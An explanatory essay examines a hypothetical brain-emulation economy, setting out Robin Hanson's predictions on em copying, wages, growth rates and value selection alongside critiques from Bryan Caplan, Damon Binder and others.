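# Brain Emulation Economies and Human Influence

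## What is a brain emulation economy?

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that responds to inputs as that brain would. Older writing calls these models "uploads". Nobody has built one. If somebody did, and if running it cost less than hiring a person, anyone with the file could copy a skilled worker as easily as a document, and ems might soon do nearly all paid work. The result would be a brain emulation economy. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has written about the idea at the greatest length, and much of the debate responds to his work. Biological people ("humans" here) would share such an economy with a great many ems copied from a few of them, which raises the question of how much wealth and influence humans would keep.

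### Copying a brain without understanding it

In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared emulating a brain to running old software on a new computer, with the brain's cells as the old machine and the mind as the program. If a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer, a programmer can watch what it does, guess how it works, and write a similar one. Or she can write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. To write the emulator, she has to know how the old machine handles instructions, but not how the program works.

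A brain emulation economy requires three technologies. Scanning must record a brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to show its cells, their types and their connections. Present methods involve chemically fixing a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and imaging each slice. Cell models must describe how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Computers must be cheap enough to run the whole emulation for less than a human wage. Hanson told Horgan that none of the three is good enough yet, but that all of them probably will be within roughly a century. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a broad transition that people see coming if cheap computers arrive last, and a narrow, surprising one if cell models arrive last.

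*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". It describes a brain by its state *x*(*t*), a rule for its next state, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and a rule for its output, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and a similar starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its own rule for the next state is also *f*, up to a relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings match. Applied exactly, this definition is too strict, since even three neurons can form a chaotic system in which tiny errors grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

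*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An employer would care about this because most jobs involve situations that no record of the worker covers.

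Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying the brain's parts should be enough to emulate it. On their account, the builders need a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which each one changes from moment to moment. Whatever the components jointly produce in the brain, they will also produce in the model. For example, if coherent oscillations among neurons bind concepts together, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate coherently even if its builders have no theory of concepts. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that in practice the builders need some understanding to tell which data matter and to test the result.

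The difficulty is deciding how small the simulated parts have to be. The approach depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and brain regions, finer detail stops affecting what happens above that level. Computers have this property, which is why an emulator can track a chip's bits and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if brains lack it too, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the workshop behind their roadmap, most participants put the right level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Two thought that an early emulation might have to go down to protein complexes. Working at a lower level requires less understanding from the builders but more computing power.

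In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals, and that any signal processor has to keep the few dimensions that carry its signals decoupled from everything else going on inside it. Weather didn't evolve to process signals, so a brain need not be as hard to model as the weather. His favourite evidence, which the writer Timothy Lee quotes in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, is that some 200,000 people already have artificial ears, which function as ears without reproducing most of an ear's physics.

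Artificial ears give his argument less support than it needs, because engineers could build them by knowing what an ear is for and measuring what goes in and what comes out. Emulation is supposed to work without that kind of understanding. As Zanichelli and colleagues report, nobody can yet infer a brain's function from its structure alone. The researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts that emulation without such understanding will work at all. The argument from parts to whole therefore holds if the cell models are good enough, and how good they need to be is still an open question in neuroscience.

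### Copies, speeds and archives

If brain emulation works, an emulated person (an "em") would have a person's skills and could be handled like software. Three consequences of this combination account for nearly all of the economics.

The most important is copying. An em can be copied onto blank hardware, making two ems with the same memories, skills and habits, which then drift apart as their experiences differ. Every human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single em in the law and then make a billion copies who are all good lawyers. Training becomes a fixed cost that can be spread over as many copies as the market will take, like the cost of writing software. The supply of workers then depends on how fast factories can make hardware, which is why Hanson expects em numbers to grow very fast and em wages to fall to near subsistence. He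 calls all the ems copied from one original human a clan.

Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, lives through a subjective year in just under nine hours and costs about as much to run as a thousand human-speed ems. An employer who needs a thousand days of work done by tomorrow can therefore hire either, and the kilo-em is the better choice when the job is hard to divide. Because signals take time to travel, kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other. A robotic body that felt natural to a kilo-em would be about a millimetre tall.

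The last of the three is storage. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so a hardware accident would erase only a few minutes of an em's memory. A firm can also save a worker at her best and start a fresh copy from that file every morning. Hanson expects most ems to be "spurs", copies that split off for a short task and then either end or retire to run very slowly and cheaply. The drawback is that a thief who steals the file gets the entire mind, including its secrets and its capacity for work. Hanson lists torture and slavery among the things that ems would fear from such theft.

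### Hanson's scenario

Hanson (1994) described the scenario before the book, in *If Uploads Come First*. He supposed that artificial intelligence is so hard to design that computers match the brain's power well before anyone can program them to think. People might then port the human mind to the new machines, as programmers port code they do not understand. From this he already derived the main results. An upload who thought a copy's life worth living would agree to be copied on borrowed money, and copies would multiply until wages fell to the lowest that any capable upload would accept, while total wealth rose. He advised readers to move their savings out of their own earning power and into other assets, and told those who would not be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

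Most other writers on uploading in those years asked whether it was possible, whether the upload would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap cites the 1994 essay as a reason to take the subject seriously, but its workshop deliberately did not cover the social consequences. Hanson returned to them in a 2016 book and published a revised edition with 18 per cent more text in 2018. He was still giving talks on the scenario in 2026, including *The Age of EM*, recorded by the Foresight Institute (Hanson, 2026).

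*The Age of Em* assumes that ems are cheap and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what a world with them would be like. Its predictions also depend heavily on other assumptions. One is that engineers can make a limited set of useful tweaks to an em's brain, but understand it too poorly to redesign it, take out the musical part and sell it separately, or merge two copies that have diverged. This keeps ems close to human psychology, and without it Hanson would have little basis for predicting how they behave. Another is that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so that em labour is worth hiring. Otherwise, ems would have to compete with AI that wasn't copied from a brain.

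Finally, Hanson assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He chooses his parameters either because they seem most likely or because they keep the analysis simple, and economists know best how to analyse supply and demand in an open market. He does not claim to have shown that governments would stay out of the way. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though he thinks the surveillance required would be hard to manage. For a reader who expects laws restricting copying, his conclusions about wages and the number of emulations describe what would happen if those laws failed.

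In this scenario, competition fills the labour market within a century or so with brain emulations, or ems, copied from about a thousand very productive humans. The ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities consisting mostly of computer hardware and cooling pipes, where they work and play in comfortable virtual realities. They work most of the time and earn little more than the cost of their hardware, energy and cooling. The typical em is a kilo-em, which runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. The economy doubles every few weeks or months, so the whole era may last only a calendar year or two, though it feels like millennia to the ems. What comes after it is unknown. Humans can no longer earn wages, so they live away from the em cities, mostly in comfort, on investments in the em economy. Their total wealth grows quickly, but their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

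Hanson (2018), in *Age of Em Paperback*, gives at least a 5 per cent chance both that something like ems will be the first machines of human-level intelligence and that his analysis will be mostly right about what happens next. That is a modest claim for so detailed a book. It combines two predictions, though, and someone could think ems quite likely and Hanson's account of them quite wrong, or the reverse.

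### What it would mean for ems to dominate

Writers on this subject often say that ems would dominate the world, which can mean at least three things: that they would dominate by headcount, by headcount multiplied by speed, or by share of work. These measures can differ widely. In a world of 10 billion humans and 100 million kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, ems are about 1 per cent of the population but do about 90 per cent of the thinking. If those kilo-ems are replaced with 100 billion retired ems running at a thousandth of human speed, ems outnumber humans ten to one but do about 1 per cent of the thinking. Share of work can differ from both headcount and total thinking. Ten million kilo-ems think as much in total as 10 billion humans, but if the humans have all retired, the ems do all the paid work.

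The right count depends on the purpose. Speed-weighted numbers are the best guide to how much hardware and energy ems use, because running costs follow them. Headcount matters most if the law gives each mind one vote, but it can change sharply with the number of spurs alive at a given moment. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, partly for this reason, and finds votes weighted by speed more feasible.

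None of the three is power, as the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in a critique of the book for Econlib (2016). He wrote that, on Hanson's own account, ems would dominate humans only in the sense that ordinary workers, who do the work, dominate shareholders, who collect the returns. Caplan found this comforting, but the comfort depends on the shareholders' claims holding up. Shareholders also seldom run the firms they own, which shows that human influence can take several forms.

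Income and wealth are the simplest kinds of human influence to define. They are what humans can buy and what fraction of all assets they own. Control of firms and assets is separate, since a pensioner can draw a good income from a fund whose managers make every decision about the companies in it. Political power covers votes, offices and the ability to make and enforce law, including the property law on which the pensioner's income depends. Humans might also have influence through the values they pass on to their successors, even if no living human had any money or office left. An em begins with a human's memories and attachments, which gives this last kind of influence an initial advantage that it would lack with a machine built from scratch. It is doubtful that this advantage would last. Hanson expects ems to reject many values that people now cherish, and in 1994 he expected competition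 to favour those uploads whose values produced the highest long-term return.

Nearly all of this can be argued without deciding whether ems would be conscious. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success is an emulation that can do every task of some job normally done by humans, and they judge that reaching this point requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. An em that drafts a contract as well as the lawyer it was copied from earns the same fee whether or not it feels anything, and Hanson pointed out to Gizmodo that it would also argue for its own consciousness as well as she could. The question first matters when the argument concerns values, because someone who believes that ems have no experiences is unlikely to take much comfort in their keeping human customs after taking over the world.

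## Would emulations outnumber humans?

Emulations would outnumber humans if making another copy were still profitable after the first eight billion. That depends on how much a copy can earn, how much its hardware costs, and whether any government manages to stop the copying.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson set out the argument in 1994 by imagining an em who practises contract law. She has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with her skills but none of these. Hanson supposed that the lawyer might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. For that, a copy with no savings would have to earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living.

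Nobody has to give the copy anything. If contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. In symbols (Hanson used none), she agrees to another copy whenever

*w* ≥ *c* + *d* + *m*,

where *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the cost of energy, cooling and upkeep, *d* is the loan repayment on the hardware, and *m* is whatever else she thinks a copy of hers should have. Each new copy adds a lawyer to the market and pushes *w* down slightly. While the wage stays above the other side of the inequality, she and all her existing copies have the same reason to agree to the next one. Copying stops when the wage has fallen to *c* + *d* + *m*.

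Ems who refuse to make copies do not slow this down. Suppose 1,000 ems can practise contract law and hardware costs $1 an hour, including the loan. Of the 1,000, 990 will not let a copy work for less than $20 an hour, but the other ten will accept $2. Once the wage drops below $20, the 990 stop making copies, but the ten continue until the wage reaches $2. By then, their copies do nearly all the work. Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many willing ems for them to collude to keep wages up. Copies would also enter trades where no em was trained, provided the wage covered training as well as hardware.

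The argument holds even if the lawyer can't choose whether to be copied. If the law treated ems as property, an owner would run another copy whenever its work was worth more than the cost of its hardware, and the value of an hour's work would fall in the same way. Hanson points out that owners would then make little profit from slaves.

Hanson thought that some clans might centrally limit how many copies they made, to keep wages high enough to recover the cost of training. A clan with a rare skill could do this until another clan learned the skill. How low wages fall therefore depends on how many capable clans compete.

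### How low wages would go

Hanson's later estimate, in *The Age of Em*, accounts for that competition. By the time builders have scanned 1,000 humans whose ems compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. If those cost $1 an hour, almost no em would earn more than about $4 an hour, even in a trade that used to pay humans $100 an hour.

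Time off accounts for some of the gap between $1 and $4. Hanson guesses that ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, so an em whose hardware runs for all 24 has to earn $2 per working hour to cover the hardware's cost. Spurs skip most of the rest and leisure, so he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. An em this poor need not go hungry or live in squalor, but she has very little to spend on anything besides the hardware that runs her.

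The factor of four is a judgement, and nobody has evidence to test it against. It matters less than the cost of hardware. Copying lowers wages towards that cost, so ems would displace few humans if hardware cost $100 an hour and would undercut nearly everyone if it cost ten cents. The cost would also fall over time. In Hanson's 2001 growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a population explosion of machine minds makes consumption per mind fall as fast as computer prices. An em who spends most of her wages on computing could still buy as much of it as before.

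Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* says that a surge in demand for computing hardware could raise its price in the short run, though better technology would very likely bring it down again. During such a shortage, em wages would have to cover the higher price, and the extra money would go to chip makers.

### Counting heads

A population of 1,000 ems would pass 8 billion after 23 doublings. That would take 23 months if the population doubled every month, or about 345 years if it doubled every 15 years, which is roughly how long the world economy now takes to double.

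The slow figure is misleading because the em population can grow faster than the economy. While ems are few, investors can divert hardware to them from other uses. At $1 an hour, 1,000 ems running around the clock cost about $9 million a year, and 100 million cost about $880 billion, which is still less than 1 per cent of present world output. Getting from 1,000 to 100 million takes about 17 of the 23 doublings, so the size of the economy hardly matters until the last six. Eight billion ems would cost about $70 trillion a year at that price, well over half of present world output, so the last doublings depend heavily on cheaper hardware or a larger economy.

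Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, modelled a similar take-off for robots in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026). In his simplest version, a fully automated sector with capital *K* reinvests everything it makes, growing at rate *g*, and also receives a fraction *s* of the rest of the economy's output *Y* each year:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*.

If investors put in 13 per cent of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, the new sector matches the old economy in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less little more than doubles the time because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output. In his detailed model, electricity output takes about four years to double, while the number of robots goes from near zero to tens of millions.

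All of these headcounts assume human speed; the same money would run only a thousandth as many kilo-ems.

### Would the economy double every month?

Hanson expects an em economy to grow much faster than ours mainly because its factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today a firm that doubles its factories soon runs out of people to staff them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate, though the size of the increase is disputed.

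*The Age of Em* estimates a doubling time of one month. One of Hanson's two reasons, both quoted in Caplan's review on Econlib, is that a 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. Hanson infers that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

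His other argument rests on the history of growth. The economy sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. The book calculates that if the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every week to every month. Hanson calls this a weak clue. With round doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry, growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Repeating the first factor gives a new doubling time of about three weeks, and repeating the second gives about twelve. There are only two past jumps, and the answer changes by a factor of nearly four depending on which one a forecaster picks.

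Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He objected that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy, including zoning and other regulations, scarce natural resources, and any crucial job that ems did badly and humans had to do at human speed. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that someone could have made the same objection before farming or industry. He argued that obstacles delayed those eras but people eventually overcame them, and that a city or nation that might dominate the world by removing such obstacles would have a strong incentive to do so.

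Caplan sharpened the objection in his second Econlib post, arguing that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He considered one in a million a generous probability for monthly doubling even if ems arrived, and he predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would side with him. Hanson answered in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seemed to accept what standard growth models imply when factories can make substitutes for workers. He added that growth rates had already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, each time in less than one of the previous era's doubling times.

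Hanson explains in his replies why somebody would eventually overcome the obstacles, but not how fast an economy would grow afterwards. That depends on how quickly mines, power stations and machine shops can together produce more of themselves. A desktop 3D printer is a poor guide to that speed because its plastic and electricity are supplied from outside.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, addressed that problem using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers replaced every worker and that production methods stayed as they were in 2017, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He found that their output could double roughly every year. In the detailed version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the doubling time is 9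 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the plants run, and about 14 to 26 months if people also consume part of the output. Binder lists Hanson's 2001 model among the earlier estimates consistent with his own.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that methods chosen to suit cheap labour would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months, and Binder thinks existing methods cannot go much faster. Those figures assume that permits and other regulation, the obstacle Caplan mentioned first, take no time.

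Part 3 also contains a small equation that makes Caplan's "accelerating series" precise. Suppose that existing capital turns out new capital at rate *a*, and that new capital takes a time *τ* to install. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* e^(−*gτ*).

With no installation delay, an economy that doubles monthly has to produce new capital equal to about 69 per cent of its existing stock each month. If installation takes three months, the economy grows eightfold before new capital comes into use, so it has to produce new capital equal to about five and a half times its existing stock each month. An economy that doubles yearly can offset the same delay with capital that is only about a fifth more productive. Hanson's quickly built modular buildings would shorten the delay, but they would have to shorten it a great deal.

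In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that robots made with present technology could double in number in about a year. They think the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks as technology improves, noting that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. Monthly doubling is therefore a reasonable guess for a mature em economy, but probably too fast for its early years.

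Caplan's ceiling on growth looks too low, though, if ems can do every job. He would allow at most twice the present growth rate, while a yearly doubling is about fifteen times the present rate. His point about jobs that ems do badly is also weaker than it sounds. As Binder notes, if humans still have to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen can move to it, and output can grow twentyfold before human workers run short.

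Computing is the more serious reason to doubt that Binder's figures apply to ems. He assumes that a quadrillion operations per second can match a brain. If robots and computing each cost ten times as much as in his central case, the economy still doubles in just over two years, but he granted in the discussion under Part 1 that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially. An emulation has to reproduce a brain's cells as well as do its work, so early ems might well fall at the expensive end of that range.

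Slower growth does not affect the argument about wages, which depends only on cheap hardware and an open labour market. Ems would still come to outnumber humans, but later. At one doubling a year, they would pass 8 billion in 23 years, or sooner if investors diverted hardware to them at the start. They could also pass 8 billion without any economic growth. Davidson and Hadshar report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. If the whole cost of running an em fell that fast, the budget that supported 100 million ems would support 8 billion about 13 years later.

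Hanson's estimate that the entire em era would take a year or two does not hold if the economy doubles yearly. The same growth would then take one or two decades, and humans and their governments would have that much longer to respond.

### Who would want so many workers?

A reader named Bill Woolsey asked under Caplan's first post on Econlib what the ems would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. Woolsey then asked under the second post why humans, if they were in charge, would let so many resources go into increasing the number of ems.

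Hanson's reply describes where the output goes, but not why anybody would pay for it. His 1994 argument is a better answer. A lender who finances an em gets the money back with interest and can finance another, without caring how many ems there are. This continues as long as people with capital would rather have more of it later than spend it now. If they spend half of the output on themselves, growth slows but doesn't stop; Binder finds that his automated economy would then double every 20 months. Rival companies and countries might reinvest much more than half, since whoever reinvests less falls behind.

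Owners might eventually want nothing more that ems could make, and the em population would then level off, perhaps below 8 billion. It would also stay smaller if other kinds of AI did the work more cheaply. Em wages would be low in either case, because anyone who offered more than the cost of hardware could still have another copy within minutes. Low wages are therefore a safer prediction than enormous numbers, which depend on high demand for em labor.

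### Bans, copy limits and taxes

Voters who object to competition from foreign workers would probably object far more to competition from ems. In 1994 Hanson thought governments might ban uploading, or ban or restrict copying. But he thought that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would develop ems anyway, so a ban would only delay them. Binder makes the same argument about robots. If the United States bans them, China gains a vastly larger industrial base, and if both countries ban them, they still have to permanently stop everyone else.

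The strength of this argument depends on the growth rate. If only one country allowed ems, and it started with 1 per cent of world output, its economy would need to double between six and seven times to match the rest of the world combined. That would take under seven months at one doubling a month, but more than six years at one a year, which would give other countries time to cut off its chip supply, threaten it, or allow ems too. Slow growth therefore makes a ban easier to maintain, and Hanson's claim that permissive places would quickly dominate depends on the same growth rate that Caplan disputed.

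Enforcement within each country is a separate problem, and Hanson thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. An em is a file, so it can cross a border over any network, and in 1994 he suggested that people might use cryptography to hide illegal copies. But a billion ems would be much harder to hide than one, because they would need a great many chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. The hot, dense cities of Hanson's scenario would be obvious. Inspectors who watched only chip factories and large users of power would miss some illegal ems, possibly including stolen ones working as slaves, but they could still prevent an em majority. This would become harder as hardware improved and the same number of ems fit into a smaller building.

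Limits on the number of copies give people a reason to cheat. If a limit holds the wage at $20 an hour and hardware costs $1 an hour, anyone who runs an unlicensed copy makes $19 an hour, and the more the limit raises wages, the more profitable cheating becomes. Employers could also get around the limit legally by running their licensed ems faster. A million ems running at a thousand times human speed do as much work as a billion at human speed. A government that wanted to protect jobs would therefore have to limit total computing rather than the number of ems, but one that cared only about humans being outnumbered would not need to limit speed.

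Hanson preferred taxes. A tax on ems and their copies would leave total wealth growing more slowly than in a free market but faster than in a world without ems, and the government could pay the proceeds to those who lost out, mostly humans. He acknowledged that, counted per copy, this takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. A tax also makes each em more expensive and so reduces their number. Inspections would still be needed, since the tax office has to know how many ems are running and how fast. But evading a tax of $1 an hour gains someone much less than evading a limit worth $19, so a modest tax can work with weaker enforcement.

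### Would delay make things worse?

Hanson also argued that delaying ems would be harmful. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so when it failed, ems could multiply and run fast from the first day. The change would then be more sudden, with a greater risk of war and unrest. Hanson thought it would also be more unequal, because the earliest ems could build up experience and a track record before latecomers started, and billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. He concluded that people should, if anything, try to develop the technology sooner. *The Age of Em* still recommends speeding up work on cell models.

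Arithmetic supports his claim that a delay would make the change more sudden. If running an em costs $1 an hour when the technology is ready, cost is the main natural limit on their numbers, and a population of 8 billion has to wait for the economy to grow or for hardware to get cheaper. If a ban holds for 13 years and the cost falls to about one cent an hour, that limit would be gone by the time the ban ended, and the world could run 8 billion ems at once for less than 1 per cent of its present output.

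Hanson's case on inequality is weaker. The first ems have a large advantage if scanning a new brain is very expensive compared with copying one already scanned. A ban that stopped brain research while the computer industry carried on would widen that cost gap. But a government could allow research and forbid only the commercial use of ems. Scanning would then get cheaper during the ban, and thousands of people might enter the market on the day it ended. Hanson makes a similar point in a footnote about machines that build things atom by atom, which would probably arrive less suddenly after a delay because ordinary manufacturing would have caught up a little.

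Delay also gives people time for preparations that Hanson himself recommends, such as putting savings into assets that don't depend on wages and building the institutions that would let people do so. A sudden change that savers and courts have prepared for might do less damage than a gradual one that takes them by surprise. His argument is strongest against a ban that covers brain research but not chip making, and a government might well choose such a ban, since it would cost existing industries the least.

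## Whose minds would be copied, and would they stay human?

If anyone with money can copy any willing em, the ems in the labour market need not be representative of humanity. Most will be copies of whoever does each job best for the price, and that could be very few people.

### A thousand originals

An em has to be trained only once, so an industry that needs 10,000 patent lawyers can copy the best applicant instead of hiring the best 10,000. If the training costs $1 million, that is $100 of training per copy.

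Low em wages make the competition between originals harsher. A human lawyer who gets 5 per cent less done than her rival earns about 5 per cent less. But suppose that em hardware costs $1 an hour and an hour of the best em lawyer's work also sells for $1. Copies of an em who gets 5 per cent less done would earn 95 cents an hour, too little to pay for their hardware, so they would be driven out of the market.

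In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of copies of one human. Those 1,000 originals would equal one in every 8 million people now alive, and if 8 billion ems were split equally among the clans, each would have 8 million members. He thinks ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Familiarity would concentrate the population further, because everyone would know the common clans by a single name, such as "John", and know what to expect of them, so rarer clans would face discrimination.

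Some forces work against concentration. Hanson wrote in 1994 that a large family of copies might think too much alike for trades that need creativity, though sameness could help in contract law, where clients pay for a known reputation. Different jobs also suit different people. The figure of 1,000 clans is a guess about how these forces balance, but with 100 or 100,000, nearly every human would still have no em copied from them.

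Hanson infers what the people scanned would be like from the traits associated with productivity today. He expects ems to be smart, gritty, mindful, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and rarely neurotic, and disproportionately likely to be married, religious and early risers. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, when he expects productivity to peak. Older people also tend to be more trusting and to lie less. The first scans would destroy the brain and would mostly be of people at the height of their careers. Later scans would be of promising young people, who can learn more.

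The list of traits is less well supported than the argument for concentration. It relies on correlations among ordinary workers in human jobs, and a trait that goes with slightly higher pay across millions of people may do little to help an employer identify the best thousand. Some traits, such as marriage, may also be partly a result of earning well.

### How values could shift

Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would let natural selection act on human values again. Such selection is slow among humans. The Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority, because children take decades to grow up and often reject their parents' values. Copies of an emulation are adults at once and start with exactly the original's values.

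This selection could at first give the em population very unusual values even if each em thought just as her original did. If one human in a million had both the ability and the attitudes that the em economy rewards, that would be 8,000 people, several times the number of clans Hanson expects, so ems could be copied from them alone. After that, Hanson expects ems' values to change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

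Hanson expected selection to favour ems who value life even when it is hard and badly paid, and who don't see the end of a copy as a death. Suppose a venture returns twenty times the cost of a copy when it works, but nine copies in ten fail, run out of money and lose their hardware. An em who regards each failure as a death will refuse. Hanson imagined another who regards it as no worse than forgetting a party because she was drunk, so she accepts, and on average her clan doubles its money.

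Selection would still not favour recklessness. If a clan reinvests everything and its wealth is multiplied by *r* in each period, its long-run growth rate is the average of log *r*. Repeating a bet that can reduce *r* to zero will eventually ruin the clan, however well the bet pays the rest of the time. Hanson inferred that ems would come to value short-term returns roughly logarithmically, so they would readily risk single copies but not the clan's whole fortune. For similar reasons, ems who made copies merely because they liked their company would multiply at first and lose out later. Leisure that improved their work enough to justify the time would survive, and other "frills" would disappear. He thought the wish for children would be the hardest value to change, because raising a child would rarely be worth the cost when trained adults could be copied.

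Lenders could speed up this selection. They want to be repaid for financing copies, so they would look for capable people with, in Hanson's words, "the most extreme and pliable values", without waiting for less suitable ems to go bankrupt. Hanson added that experimenters might use the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and rerun each trial from an identical saved mind until something worked. He did not advocate this, and suspected that human values already varied enough to make it unnecessary.

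### Would employers want docile ems?

The effect of selection on ems depends on what kind of worker is most productive, and Hanson and Caplan disagree about that. Hanson expects workaholics who are still recognisably human and who gossip, form friendships and fall in love.

In his review on Econlib, Caplan asked why employers would not instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble people with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. He later predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that neither most humans nor the courts would see ems as human. Whoever paid for the first copies would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal restraint, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves would be not knowing how much they could do.

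In a June 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, Caplan gave the example of an owner who threatens to kill every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile. She would have to kill nine in ten of them, which would be unprofitable. With ems, she could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see how much they produced, and demand the same from all the others. Caplan wrote on Econlib that July that docile ems would be cheaper still, because the owner would not have to spend anything on frightening them.

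Hanson replied that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that threats of pain do not motivate those people. Caplan answered that such threats would motivate them if they could not quit. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the first Soviet bomb followed an American design that spies had supplied.

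To answer Caplan, Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He found that owners used close control and pain mainly for simple work that was easy to watch, such as rowing galleys, mining silver or picking cotton. Where work needed judgement, or where a slave could easily sabotage it, owners more often left the details to the slave and let him keep part of what he earned. Some slaves in southern cities paid their owners a fixed sum plus a percentage. Since most em jobs would be complex, Hanson concluded that investors would usually do as well by holding an em's debt as by owning the em.

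He also found that psychologists class docility as a form of passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. He found no figures on what buyers in the American South paid for docility, but they did pay more for a slave guaranteed not to run away, which suggests they valued docility.

The history in this review is shaky. Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) called it too quick and said that some of its statements were wrong. For instance, Hanson put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. Hanson also claimed that foragers kept no slaves, although some peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast did. The finding about complex work does not depend on either claim, but history offers less support than Hanson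 suggested for the hope that slavery would stay rare among ems.

The economics supports him better. Caplan says that modern slaves would earn their owners more than free workers do, because a worker who can credibly threaten to quit gets a larger share of what she produces. But when wages are already near subsistence, slavery could lower them very little. Slavery could still be more profitable if terror made people work better, but Caplan offers little evidence of this for complex jobs beyond the Soviet case.

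Hanson also pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems must be either people who expected decent treatment or people who were killed against their will. This is a good argument about healthy volunteers, but his 1994 essay suggested that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, who could not negotiate. He concedes that if the law allowed slavery, a single productive slave could supply enough copies to fill a slave sector. The law would then matter much more than the attitudes of the first volunteers.

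The owners in Caplan's scenario would also find it hard to supervise ems in person. If a human checks on a kilo-em once a day, nearly three subjective years pass between visits. Peter McCluskey, a reader who commented on Caplan's argument, compared such ems to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Owners would have to use ems as overseers, and McCluskey expected those overseers to sympathize with the ems under them much as human managers do with their staff.

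A docile clan could also still have a personality, with jokes, grudges and favourite songs. Hanson himself expects ems to be agreeable workaholics, so employers in his scenario would already be choosing some of the traits Caplan describes. Hanson's comparison with billionaires and heads of state fits em managers fairly well, but spurs would do most of the work, often in tasks lasting about an hour, and an employer might prefer someone more compliant for those.

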